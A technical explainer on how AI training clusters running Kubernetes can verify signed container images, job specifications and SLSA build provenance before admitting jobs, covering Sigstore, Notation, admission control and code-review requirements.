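# Checking signed container images and job specifications before they run on AI training clusters

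## What happens between submitting a job and its code running?

Companies train AI models on clusters of thousands of machines with accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), connected by a fast network and shared among many researchers. A researcher submits a description of a job, and scheduling software finds free machines, fetches the software the job needs and starts it. The cluster's operator can add a check to this process so that a job starts only if its software has a valid signature, its build record points to source code that a second person approved, and nothing in its description is forbidden. The check's usefulness depends on where in the process it runs and what information is available to it there.

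Slurm and Kubernetes do most of this scheduling. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes Slurm as widely used in AI clusters built like supercomputers, and Kubernetes as increasingly common for managing containers. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, has built-in points where an operator can attach checks. The steps below apply to Kubernetes, and Slurm clusters need other ways to add checks.

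### Images, Pods and the job specification

A container is a program that Linux runs with its own file system and restricted access to the rest of the machine. It starts from a container image, which packages that file system with start-up settings such as a default command. For a training job, the image typically holds Python, a deep learning library, the GPU libraries and some of the lab's own code. The file system is stored in layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added or changed. A document called the manifest lists the layers by their cryptographic hashes. A machine that already has some of the layers downloads only the others.

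A registry is a server that stores images and sends them to the machines that run them. People refer to an image by a name that ends in a tag, a digest or both. A tag is a readable label such as `latest` or `stable`, and anyone with the right access to the registry can move it to different content. A digest is a hash that identifies the exact content of an image. Changing a byte in any layer changes that layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest. If a name has both a tag and a digest, the machine uses only the digest to fetch the image, according to the *Images* page of the Kubernetes documentation.

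Kubernetes runs container images in Pods, its smallest unit. A Pod is one or more containers with shared settings, and a large training run consists of many Pods. Researchers usually submit an object such as a Job, which contains a Pod template, and a Kubernetes program called a controller creates the Pods from it. The job specification is everything the submitted object declares: image, command, mounts, identity, privileges, network and hardware.

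Here is a specification for an ordinary fine-tuning job, in which a researcher trains an existing model further on new data:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: finetune-42
  namespace: finetuning
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: finetune-runner
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.lab.example/train:stable
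        command: ["python", "/shared/finetune.py"]
        args: ["--checkpoint", "s3://models/base"]
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
        volumeMounts:
        - name: team-files
          mountPath: /shared
      volumes:
      - name: team-files
        persistentVolumeClaim:
          claimName: team-files
```

The job names its image by tag. The Python script it runs is in a shared directory, not in the image, and the researcher can edit it from a workstation at any time. The job also reads a model checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from the lab's storage service. It runs under `finetune-runner`, a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. This account is the job's workload identity, so the storage service releases the checkpoint to `finetune-runner` no matter who submitted the job. The job runs in the `finetuning`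 namespace, a named compartment of the cluster with its own accounts, stored passwords and permissions.

Kubernetes usually gives a Pod its identity as a signed token in a file inside the container. Release 1.37, in August 2026, also made certificates for Pods a stable feature (Kubernetes, 2026).

### From the researcher's request to a stored object

The researcher's command-line tool sends the specification over an encrypted connection to the API server, the component that receives, checks and stores requests to create or change objects. This request creates the Job, and the controller then sends the API server a request for each Pod. Both kinds of request follow the same sequence.

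The API server first authenticates the request by checking who sent it. It has the whole request, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, this step typically examines only the headers, the client's certificate or both. A request that fails gets error 401. One that passes gets a username and usually a list of groups. Kubernetes keeps no register of human users, so it takes the name from a certificate or from a token that the company's login service has signed. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, neither can be revoked. A stolen certificate or token therefore authenticates until it expires, although an administrator can still remove the permissions attached to the name.

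The API server uses those permissions at the authorisation step. Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists everything the server considers: the user and groups, the action, the type and name of the object, the namespace, and a few technical details of the request. In the example, the server checks whether this person may create Jobs in `finetuning`, without considering the image, the command or the service account. If no rule allows it, the server returns error 403.

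According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone allowed to run arbitrary Pods in a namespace can mount any Secret there (a stored password or token), use volumes meant for other jobs, and run under any of the namespace's service accounts. If `finetuning` also contains an account that can read the lab's best unreleased model, the researcher can use that account by naming it in the job specification, and authorisation will not prevent this.

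Rules about particular fields are enforced during admission control, when the API server can change or refuse an authorised request before storing it. Admission control has two phases, with a format check between them.

Mutating admission runs first and can rewrite the object or reject the request. Some of its controllers are part of the API server. One adds a service account to any Pod that doesn't specify one, and another, AlwaysPullImages, makes the node contact the registry before it starts each container. Others are admission webhooks, which are outside services that the API server calls over the network for a decision. Operators can install a webhook that replaces a Pod's image tag with a digest, so that `train:stable` becomes one fixed image before anything runs.

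The API server then checks the object against the definition of its type, for example that the GPU count is a number and the container has a name. This schema validation catches malformed specifications but doesn't check whether the code is safe. The Kubernetes overview of API access places it after all of admission, but the more detailed order in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* places it before the validating webhooks.

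The order matters because validating admission checks the finished object. If a signature check ran earlier, it could approve one image name and a later mutation could substitute another. During validating admission, the API server evaluates any rules the operator has written in CEL, a small rule language, and then calls the validating webhooks. Each webhook receives the username, groups, namespace, operation and entire object. According to Kubernetes, a rejection by any controller in either phase ends the request.

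So most checks on images and specifications belong in validating admission. However, the webhook receives only text. It gets the string `registry.lab.example/train:stable` and must query the registry to find a signature. It also gets the string `/shared/finetune.py`, but not the file's contents.

When the Job controller requests a Job's Pods, the request carries the controller's username instead of the researcher's. A rule about who may use which service account therefore has to check the Job, unless the operator has a trustworthy way to pass the researcher's name to the Pod. Other rules apply only to Pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, which covers a built-in set of limits on what Pods may do, enforcing mode applies to the Pods created from a Job but not to the Job itself. If a researcher's template breaks those limits, the cluster accepts the Job with at most a warning,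 but its Pods are never created.

A request that survives all this goes into the cluster's database, and nothing has run yet.

### From the stored object to a running container

The scheduler uses the hardware request and any placement rules to look for a machine, or node, with eight free GPUs, then records its choice in the Pod. It can leave a Pod waiting for days, but it does not assess the code. When a training run spans many nodes, half its Pods can occupy GPUs while waiting for the other half. Release 1.37 moved gang scheduling, which places a whole group of Pods or none of them, to beta.

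On the chosen node, an agent called the kubelet tells the container runtime, the software that manages containers on that machine, to fetch the image. The registry can reject the request if the credentials are missing or wrong, in which case the kubelet keeps retrying at intervals that grow to five minutes.

The container runtime can also reject an image. Kubernetes' 2023 post *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* demonstrates this with CRI-O, which reads a file of trusted signers and rejects any image without a matching signature. By then the API server has admitted the Pod and the scheduler has assigned it to a node, so the researcher finds a Pod stuck with the status SignatureValidationFailed. The post argues for checking this late because admission and image pulling happen on different machines, and if someone takes over the admission controller, the entire cluster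 loses enforcement. The argument is sound, but as the post notes, the check runs only when a node pulls an image. A node may not pull an image it already has on disk, which is the default behavior for a tag like `stable`.

Finally, the runtime stacks the layers into a file system, attaches the shared directory and the identity token, and launches `python /shared/finetune.py`. Python opens the script, then whatever the script imports. No earlier component has read the script or its imports. Once running, the code can reach everything `finetune-runner` can.

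### Who might misuse the path

Someone who steals a researcher's token passes authentication because the token is genuine, and passes authorisation because the researcher is allowed to create Jobs. Guo and Tomlinson list compromised credentials among the threats that firewalls and private networks often fail to stop.

An insider acting alone has the same access without stealing anything, and a better idea of where the valuable checkpoints are and what a normal job looks like. Requiring a second person's approval can stop one dishonest employee but does little against two working together. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders.

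An attacker with write access to the registry doesn't need to submit a job. They can point the `stable` tag at altered content and wait for a researcher to submit a job that uses the tag, without any change to the researcher's specification.

A poisoned dependency enters even earlier, during the build. Guo and Tomlinson cite the December 2022 attack on the deep learning library PyTorch, which involved a malicious package named torchtriton. In such an attack, the attacker doesn't need access to the lab's registry or accounts, because the lab's own build fetches the malicious code.

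Any company that runs containers faces these four problems, but they are worse when model weights are involved. A training job has to load the weights in usable form, so any code inside the job can copy them, and a lab cannot get a copy back once it has been taken. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites can limit the rate at which data leaves, which would slow the theft. That limit does not prevent sabotage, the other danger they name. A fine-tuning job writes weights as well as reading them, so hostile code in it can change what the model learns.

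### Three claims about an image

"We only run signed images" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

1. The image is unaltered. What the node runs is, byte for byte, what someone earlier put in the registry. A digest is enough to establish this, provided that the digest itself came from a trustworthy place.
2. The image came from a given builder, meaning the service that turns source code into an image. This takes a signed statement from the builder, because a digest carries no information about origin.
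3. The code in the image was reviewed: someone other than its author approved the source before the project accepted it. The evidence for this sits in the system that stores the source code, and something has to connect it to the image.

None of these implies the next. An unaltered image can still be malicious, and an official builder will build an unreviewed branch unless someone configures it not to. Each requirement therefore stops a different attack. Pinning the digest stops an attacker who moves a tag. Requiring the official builder stops an insider who assembles an image on a laptop and pushes it to the registry, but if the same insider sends a private branch through the official builder, only the requirement for reviewed code stops the attack. A poisoned dependency can pass all three checks because reviewers usually read their colleagues' changes but not the thousands of files that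 a package brings with it.

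## How does an image signature prove who made an image?

A builder can sign an image's digest to show who made the image. The builder keeps a private key secret and gives a public key to anyone who needs to check its signatures. Software combines the digest with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. An altered image has a different digest, so the old signature doesn't match it.

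An image signature proves only who signed the image. A builder can sign an image it downloaded instead of built, so connecting an image to its source code requires provenance, a signed record of the build.

### Signing with a long-lived key

Cosign is a command-line tool for signing and checking images from Sigstore, an open-source project. In the simplest setup, an administrator generates one key pair, gives the build service access to the private key and puts the public key in the cluster's admission rules. Cosign writes a small document containing the image's digest, signs the document and uploads the signature to the registry. During verification, it checks the signature and then, according to Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*, compares the digest in the document with the image's digest. Sigstore advises people to sign a digest, never a tag, because the tag might point to an image they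 didn't intend to sign.

This setup suits an isolated cluster because it needs no outside service. Its weak point is that anyone who copies the private key can sign any image from any machine until an administrator notices and removes the public key from every cluster. A key management service prevents copying by signing on request without releasing the key. However, any program with permission to call the service can still get a signature, and that signature looks the same whether the request came from the official build or from a test script.

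### Keyless signing

Keyless signing does use a key, but only for a few minutes. A certificate ties the key to the identity of the build job. Suppose a lab builds its `train` image with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service:

1. The build job gets an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short signed statement in OpenID Connect format, a common login standard. It names the repository, the branch and the workflow, which is the file that defines the build.
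2. Cosign, running inside the job, creates a key pair in memory. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the private key by signing the identity in the token.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and Cosign's signature on the identity. It then issues a certificate containing the public key, the job's identity (the subject) and the service that vouched for it (the issuer). Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.
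4. Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
5. Cosign sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log of signatures, and Rekor returns evidence that it has recorded them.
6. Cosign puts the signature, certificate and log evidence in one bundle and stores it in the registry. Since version 3, Sigstore has stored the bundle as a separate object that refers to the image, so the image's digest stays the same.

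In step 3, Fulcio also submits each certificate to a second log, called a certificate transparency log, and embeds that log's signed receipt in the certificate before returning it, according to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*. This log contains only certificates and is separate from Rekor, which contains signatures.

The logs let people detect misuse. Fulcio accepts any valid token as proof of identity, so someone who steals a token can get a genuine certificate, but doing so leaves a record that the real owner can find. Rekor makes this record hard to alter by storing its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes. Deleting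 or changing an old entry would change the root, and outside monitors would notice if they had kept a copy of the earlier root.

### What the verifier checks

Before admitting a job, the cluster's verifier fetches the bundle and makes six checks:

1. The certificate chain leads to a Fulcio root certificate that the verifier already trusts, and the certificate includes the transparency log's receipt.
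2. The certificate was valid at signing time. It has usually expired by the time anyone runs the image, so the verifier compares a trusted timestamp with the 10-minute window and ignores today's date.
3. Rekor's evidence shows that the log contains this signature.
4. The digest in the signed document matches the image.
5. The issuer is the one the lab expects.
6. The subject is the one the lab expects.

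The first four checks pass for anything properly signed with the public Sigstore service, no matter who signed it. The attacker from the previous section, who can write to the lab's registry, could use a free GitHub account to build a malicious image in their own repository and sign it there. Fulcio would correctly certify that the image came from the attacker's repository, Rekor would correctly record it, and a verifier that checks only for a valid signature would accept it. Cosign once allowed verification without a named signer, but Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* announced that the tool now requires both an expected identity and an expected issuer.

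For the lab's image, the full subject (without its web prefix) looks like this:

```text
github.com/example-lab/training-images/.github/workflows/build.yml@refs/heads/main
```

Each part of it shuts out more people:

| What the rule requires | Who can produce a signature that passes |
|---|---|
| Any valid Sigstore signature | Anyone with an account at any provider Fulcio accepts |
| GitHub Actions as issuer | Anyone with a GitHub account |
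| Also a repository owned by `example-lab` | Anyone who can run a workflow in any of the lab's repositories |
| Also the repository `training-images` | Anyone who can push a branch with a new workflow to it |
| Also the workflow `build.yml` | Anyone who can push a branch with an edited `build.yml` |
| Also the branch `main` | Anyone who can change `main` |

The last rule depends on how well `main` is protected. If the repository accepts changes to `main` without a second person's approval, an insider acting alone can still produce an image that passes. The workflow name matters even when the rule specifies the branch, because `main` may contain other workflows, such as a nightly test that signs images it didn't build.

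GitHub also lets one workflow call another. Kyverno's *Sigstore*, a documentation page for a policy engine that checks Kubernetes requests, therefore recommends using extra fields in the certificate to check both the workflow that signed the image and the workflow that called it. A sample rule on the same page demonstrates the syntax by accepting any subject that begins with `github.com/`, so a lab that copied it would trust every GitHub user.

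### Current versions of Cosign and Rekor

By August 2026, Sigstore had released Cosign 3.1.3 and was also patching the 2.6 series, which had just received a fix for a verification bypass. Version 3 made the bundle the default format, and version 4 will drop the older functions, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. A lab starting now should sign in the bundle format and update its verifiers before its signers, because old verifiers can't read everything new signers produce.

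Sigstore runs two versions of Rekor. In October 2025, its *Rekor v2 GA* described version 2 as cheaper to run, and Sigstore planned to move everyone to it. According to Sigstore's later *Rekor evolution*, the public service will instead keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future, partly because the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography will break client software anyway and the project would rather disrupt users once. Signers can still opt in to version 2.

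Rekor version 1 takes the time of signing from its own clock and leaves it out of the Merkle tree, so according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the time can change without detection. In version 2, a separate timestamp authority signs the time. This is a good reason to choose version 2 if a lab will have to trust a certificate years after its ten-minute validity ends.

NVIDIA's AICR software project wanted to monitor the public log for signatures made under its release identity that its own releases hadn't produced. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that scanning version 1 of the log ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so the scan could never catch up. Detecting such signatures was the main argument for having a log, but the team couldn't do it for a keyless identity on version 1. Version 2 lets a monitor read entries in bulk, which is about 100 times faster.

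### Notation and managed certificates

Notation, the Notary Project's signing tool, works with certificates that a company issues and manages itself. The company's certificate authority gives the build service a certificate that may last months or years, and the build service keeps the matching private key, usually in a key management service. Notation signs the image's descriptor, a short record that includes the digest. The Notary Project's *Signature specification* also provides for signed creation and expiry times, and a timestamp from an outside authority.

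The verifier reads a trust policy that lists the accepted certificate authorities and signers. Matching the signer's identity is as important as it is with Sigstore, but here the identity is whatever name the company put in the certificate. If one certificate serves the whole build service, the policy can't distinguish between images built from `main` and images built from a private branch. The lab would need a separate certificate for each protected workflow and control over which jobs can use each key.

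In return, Notation supports revocation, which lets the certificate authority declare a certificate invalid if its key leaks. Version 1.3.0 checks for revocation by default. It queries an online status service and, if that is unavailable, reads a published list of revoked certificates, according to CNCF's *Notary Project announces Notation v1.3.0 and tspclient-go v1.0.0* (2025). An isolated cluster must be able to reach one of these sources, and the Notary Project's *Frequently asked questions* page explains that Notation has no built-in way to redirect the lookup for disconnected sites. According to the same page, one valid signature is always enough. A lab that wants to require signatures from both its build service and its security team needs another tool to enforce this.

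Notation makes sense for a lab that already runs a certificate authority well. Keyless signing is better for limiting a training cluster to images built from a particular branch, because the build system supplies the repository, workflow and branch for each signature.

### Public or private Sigstore

The public service is free and other people watch its logs. But its entries are permanent, and each keyless entry includes a certificate that names the repository, workflow and branch. If a lab names repositories or images after unreleased models, those names can become public along with the time of every build. Signing also requires a connection to Fulcio and Rekor, which an isolated build system doesn't have.

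A cluster with no internet access can still verify an image signed elsewhere, because the bundle includes the log's evidence. It also needs a copy of the trusted root, a file with the public keys and certificates of the Sigstore services, which someone has to bring in.

A private Sigstore instance solves the secrecy problem and lets isolated builds sign, but it takes some work to run. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes deploying Fulcio, Rekor and a certificate log without major problems, apart from fixes to make them run behind the company's internal network software. Most of the difficulty was in delivering the trusted root to every machine and keeping it current. Sigstore recommends doing this with The Update Framework (TUF), which distributes signed files and protects against substituted or outdated copies. Petrov considered one TUF server that generated new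 root keys every time it restarted. Another used a hash algorithm that Cosign doesn't accept, until Petrov bypassed its command-line tool.

Kyverno then couldn't get the keys. Version 1.18.2 looked for the Rekor and Fulcio keys in separate files, although the trusted root already contained them, and it couldn't find files that Petrov's server listed in a delegated index. The test Pod didn't start. The Kyverno project accepted a fix from Petrov. The sample policy in the article accepts any subject on the company's own Git server, so it blocks outsiders' signatures but would accept one from an employee's personal repository on that server. Red Hat sells a packaged version of the private service for companies that don't want to assemble their own.

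A private instance also removes outside scrutiny. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehavior by Fulcio or Rekor may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. In a lab, the same few administrators might run Fulcio, Rekor and the cluster, and one of them could issue a certificate in the name of the official build and hide the log entry. A separate team should keep its own copy of the log's root hashes and watch for unexpected entries. Fulcio's signing key also needs protection, since anyone who controls it can create a certificate for any subject.

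*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly private design from August 2026. It runs a local Fulcio and keeps Fulcio's key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. A build job sends the image's digest, component list and provenance to a central service, which creates the one-time key, obtains the certificate and signs. Kyverno admits the image only if the certificate belongs to an authorized user and there is proof that the log contains the signature.

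This design still uses the public Rekor log. A lab that needs secrecy or isolation would have to replace it, and Fotiou and colleagues note that attackers have searched public certificate logs for new targets. They report few measurements. Log entries typically appeared about 12 minutes after submission, which would delay a researcher who rebuilds an image several times an hour. Sigstore puts the wait for Rekor v2 at a few seconds, so a private log could probably avoid most of that delay. Fotiou and colleagues call the whole system's overhead negligible because it consists of ordinary signature checks, but they give no benchmark. That is plausible for the checks themselves, but it leaves out the time spent fetching bundles when thousands of Pods start at once.

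Creating keys centrally also gives only limited protection. The build job no longer has a signing key, but it has an access token for the signing service, and a thief with the token can get a malicious image signed. The paper describes this weakness, and its design relies on monitoring to catch malicious signatures. If a monitor checks the log every hour, a malicious signature can go unnoticed for up to an hour. The proposed remedy is a waiting period between the log entry and admission, which also delays urgent fixes. Central key creation has a second drawback for a training cluster. The certificate names the user who obtained the token, so Kyverno can't use it to require a particular repository, workflow or branch.

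### Key rotation, revocation and old signatures

To rotate a long-lived key, the lab accepts both the old and new public keys for a while, re-signs the images still in use, and then removes the old key. If the private key is stolen, the administrator removes the old public key immediately, and every image signed only with the stolen key fails verification until the lab has checked and re-signed it.

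Keyless build jobs have no lasting key to rotate, but Fulcio and Rekor do. As Sigstore recommends, the trusted root lists when each of their keys was valid, so a verifier can check a two-year-old signature against the keys that were valid then. The signature can still be verified after an old log closes, provided that the registry still has the bundle with its proof.

Sigstore has no revocation for Fulcio's certificates, because they expire too soon for revocation to be of much use. The signature doesn't expire, so if an attacker gets a malicious image signed under the lab's official build identity, the image will pass the signature check indefinitely. Removing the identity from the admission rules would block it, along with every good image from the same workflow. Fotiou and colleagues recommend blocking the malicious digest at admission, removing the compromised identity and rebuilding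 clean images. A signed image also still passes the signature check after someone finds a vulnerability in it, so a lab that wants to stop running such images needs a separate rule on age or known vulnerabilities.

A signature algorithm can also become insecure over time. Most of Sigstore has relied on ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let an operator choose which algorithms Fulcio and Rekor accept. The company also implemented two quantum-resistant methods, LMS and ML-DSA. A lab with a private Sigstore instance could switch before the public service does, but once it stopped trusting ECDSA, it would have to re-sign every old image it still wanted to run.

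## How does build provenance connect an image to reviewed source?

A signature on the `train` image doesn't identify the source code that went into it. For that, a lab needs provenance, in which the builder records the image's digest, its source and the build settings. Signatures on the Kubernetes project's public images also lack this information. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), they show that an image went through the official publishing process, but not how it was built or from which source.

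### What a provenance record contains

Build provenance usually combines two open formats. The outer one is the in-toto statement, named after an open-source project for recording how people produce software. A statement has a subject (the name and digest of an artifact), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself, such as a test result, a list of components or a build record). A signed statement is called an attestation.

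The inner format, for build records, comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification that grew out of an internal system at Google. Its current version is 1.2. Here is a record for the image in the fine-tuning job, with shortened hashes and no web prefixes:

```text
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{                              # which image
    "name": "registry.lab.example/train",
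    "digest": {"sha256": "4be1c7..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "slsa.dev/provenance/v1", # what kind of claim
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "lab.example/container-build/v1",
      "externalParameters": {                # what someone requested
        "repository": "github.com/example-lab/training-images",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{             # what the builder fetched
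        "uri": "git+github.com/example-lab/training-images",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "7d03fa..."}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {                          # who built it
      "builder": {"id": "github.com/example-lab/image-builder/
          .github/workflows/container.yml@refs/tags/v3"}
    }
  }
}
```

The build type defines what the parameters mean. Whoever started the build sets the external parameters, here a repository and a branch. The branch `main` changes with every merge, so the exact source appears under `resolvedDependencies` as a commit hash, which identifies one snapshot of the repository.

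VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, advises recording the revision that the builder actually fetched, not just a branch. It also warns that filling in a field doesn't prove the value is correct. A build script can write any commit into a JSON file, so the record is only as trustworthy as the system that wrote and signed it.

### Which build level makes provenance hard to forge

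SLSA's *Build* grades that system:

- Level 0 means no guarantees at all.
- At level 1, provenance exists. It may be incomplete or unsigned, and forging it is trivial. It still catches honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. This reveals tampering after the build, but someone who deliberately attacks the build may still find forgery easy.
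- At level 3, the platform also stops builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing secret away from any step that a user defines.

Level 3 is therefore the first level at which the build's own author would struggle to forge the provenance. If `build.yml` both builds the `train` image and signs its provenance, everything it runs has permission to sign, including a step that a researcher adds and the installation script of any package the build downloads. Any of them could sign a statement with an invented commit. In the example above, `build.yml` instead calls a shared workflow in a separate repository, `image-builder`, which runs apart from the researcher's steps and signs under its own identity. Stackable, which distributes open-source data software for Kubernetes, uses a similar design for its public images, in which a trusted builder, isolated from the project's own workflow,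 creates and signs the provenance.

SLSA Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself, for example by a malicious administrator. SLSA suggests asking how many employees have privileged access to the platform and whether using that access requires two people. Those employees may also run the training cluster, as may the operators of a private Sigstore instance.

Accurate provenance also doesn't stop a bad build. An insider who builds a private branch on the official builder gets a level 3 record that correctly names the private branch. The cluster has to check the branch in that record and refuse the image.

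### Which record shows that a second person approved the change

SLSA's build levels don't cover code review. SLSA once had a single scale from 1 to 4 that included source control, but version 1.0 dropped source control and version 1.2 brought it back as a separate source track. A supplier that advertises an image as "SLSA level 3" probably means the build track, so the label doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the source.

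SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history and a signed record of how each new revision was created. At level 3, the system that hosts the source enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches. Those rules might include review, but only level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

Under SLSA's level 4 review rules, approval applies to the final version of a change, so a researcher who edits the change after approval needs a new one. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an AI agent submits a change and the researcher who prompted it approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, so the change needs a second human reviewer.

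An organization can permanently exempt what SLSA calls trusted robots from two-person review. One example is Dependabot, a program that updates dependencies. A level 4 commit may therefore contain a new version of a package that no human looked at. This seems like the wrong exemption for a training cluster, since a poisoned dependency is one of the attacks the lab is trying to stop.

The source host reports a revision's level in a signed summary that includes the commit's hash, so a verifier can take the commit from the build provenance and look up the matching summary. However, SLSA 1.2 leaves the format of the underlying review records to each source host, so a tool that reads one host's records may not read another's. The summary format also permits only source levels 0 to 3, although the track has a level 4. This looks like an oversight. Until SLSA fixes it, a lab could record two-person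 review in a custom property, which starts with `ORG_SOURCE_`, and have its verifier require that property.

### Checking provenance before a job starts

A verifier that follows SLSA's guidance would check the `train` image in this order:

1. Verify the signature on the statement and identify the signer.
2. Compare the digest in the subject with the image's digest. Without this step, an attacker could attach a good image's provenance to a bad image.
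3. Check that the predicate type is SLSA provenance. The same builder might also sign test results, which don't establish where the source came from.
4. Look up the signer and the builder's ID together in a list of trusted builders. The ID is only text inside the statement, so the verifier has to know which signer may use it. The list also sets the highest level at which the lab trusts each builder, whatever level the builder claims for itself.
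5. Compare the source repository with the one the lab expects for this image. This catches a build from someone's modified copy of the repository.
6. Compare the build type and the external parameters, including the branch, with expected values. Reject any parameter the verifier doesn't recognize.

The last step matters because parameters can change what a build produces. If a parameter selects the server that supplies Python packages, for example, a researcher could start a build from the right repository, branch and commit and still get different packages. A verifier that ignored unfamiliar parameters would accept the image. SLSA advises keeping such settings in a file in the repository, where they go through the same change process as code. The external parameters then stay the same from build to build, which makes them simple to compare.

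Clusters can enforce these comparisons with existing tools. Alauda's *Source Code Repository Verification*, for example, shows how to use Kyverno to admit only images whose provenance names an expected repository.

SLSA's comparison of provenance with expected values is meant to stop an attacker who can start builds and upload images but can't write to the source repository. A lab's researchers usually can write to it. Requiring images to be built from `main` helps against them only if no one can change `main` on their own, which depends on the controls in SLSA's source track.

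### Why the expected values are the hard part

The first four checks can use the same settings for every image. For the last two, someone has to know that the `train` image should be built from the `main` branch of `training-images` with particular parameters. They also have to update those values whenever a team renames a repository or changes its build.

This is manageable for images the lab builds itself but harder for outside images, because each project has its own arrangements. *One Signed Answer* lists what a user would need to know about every project: who builds the image, which identity signs the provenance, which builder the provenance names and which repository the source comes from. There is often no standard place to look this up. *Project’s Implementation of Supply Chain Security*, from CNCF TAG Security, the security group of the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, acknowledges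 that there is no proven best practice for documenting how users should use provenance.

SLSA describes three ways to obtain expected values. In one, a verifier accepts the first version of an image and raises an alert if the provenance of later versions differs. This takes little work, but researchers often create new images, and an attacker can avoid the comparison by choosing a new name. In another, the image's producer declares the values. SLSA recommends protecting these declarations against changes made by one person alone. Otherwise, a researcher could add a private repository to the list of expected sources.

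The third method is to tie each image name permanently to a source repository and define everything else in that repository. This is probably the best choice for a lab's own images. The registry could reserve the name `train` for builds from `training-images`, and a second person would have to approve a new entry for each new image before it could run with access to model weights. After that, researchers could rebuild the image as often as they liked without anyone changing the cluster's rules.

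### Letting one verifier do the work

With a verification summary attestation, each cluster needs to trust only the verifier and no longer needs its own list of expected values. The verifier checks the provenance once and signs a short in-toto statement containing the image's digest, the verifier's name, the time, the policy it applied, the result and the levels it confirmed.

The Kubernetes project adopted this approach for registry.k8s.io, its public image registry, and announced it in October 2026. Projects upload images to a staging registry. According to Kubernetes' *The Invisible Rewrite* (2026), a program called kpromo copies an image to the public registry and signs it after contributors review a request to publish it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, kpromo now also checks each image's provenance when publishing it and records the result in a signed summary. It uses separate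 accounts to sign images and summaries, so someone who stole only the image-signing account couldn't produce a valid summary.

To check a summary, a user runs one Cosign command with the expected signing account and then looks for the right verifier name, the result "PASSED" and a high enough build level. These values are the same for every project in the registry.

According to the documentation, images from Kubernetes' own releases since version 1.38.0-beta.0, including new patch releases of older versions, have a summary with at least build level 1. Other projects that use the registry can attach provenance to their images, but an image can be signed without having provenance. Coverage therefore depends on each project's build, and some images from registry.k8s.io may not pass.

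The sample command accepts SLSA build levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 is a low minimum because it doesn't require signed provenance, although Kubernetes does sign the provenance of its release images. An operator could require level 3, but the cluster might then reject official images. The command checks only build levels, so a pass doesn't show that anyone reviewed the source. The review before publication doesn't show this either, because approving an image for release is different from reading the code inside it.

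Few training images come from registry.k8s.io, so the design is more useful to an AI lab than the summaries themselves. A lab could run its own verifier to check each image as it arrives in the registry. The verifier could also find the commit in the provenance, fetch the source summary for that commit, and record both results in one statement, so that the cluster would need only one rule. Google Cloud uses summaries in a similar way for virtual machine images in its managed Kubernetes service.

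The lab would be placing a lot of trust in that verifier, because anyone who controlled its signing identity could approve any image. A summary also reflects the lab's policy on the day of the check, so if the lab later stopped trusting a builder, the old summaries would still pass until the cluster rejected them by date. The cluster also has to be able to fetch the evidence. A June post by Kubernetes (2026) describes sending all signature requests for registry.k8s.io to one region. If that region fails, people can still download images but can't verify their signatures, and a cluster that requires verification would refuse new Pods. A lab can avoid this by copying signatures and summaries into its own registry along with the images.

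### How often people publish and check provenance

Publishing provenance has become easier, at least for software packages. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveyed the main registries in October. Since July 2025, npm, the JavaScript registry, has generated SLSA provenance by default for packages published with its token-free method, if the build runs on GitHub's or GitLab's hosted service. RubyGems merged support for automatic attestations in April 2026, so far only for GitHub builds.

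PyPI, the registry that supplies most Python packages, also gets attestations by default from projects that publish from GitHub without a stored token. These attestations record which project workflow uploaded a file, but they don't contain SLSA build provenance. Nesbitt looked up a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, and found a single attestation of this kind. So a lab that wants SLSA provenance for the packages in its training images often won't find it on PyPI.

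*One Signed Answer* reports that few people check the provenance of Kubernetes images themselves. This is the maintainers' impression, not a count, but they run the registry and built the summaries to solve this problem. Nesbitt also points to a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, co-authored by Sivana Hamer. It found that complex implementation and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adoption.

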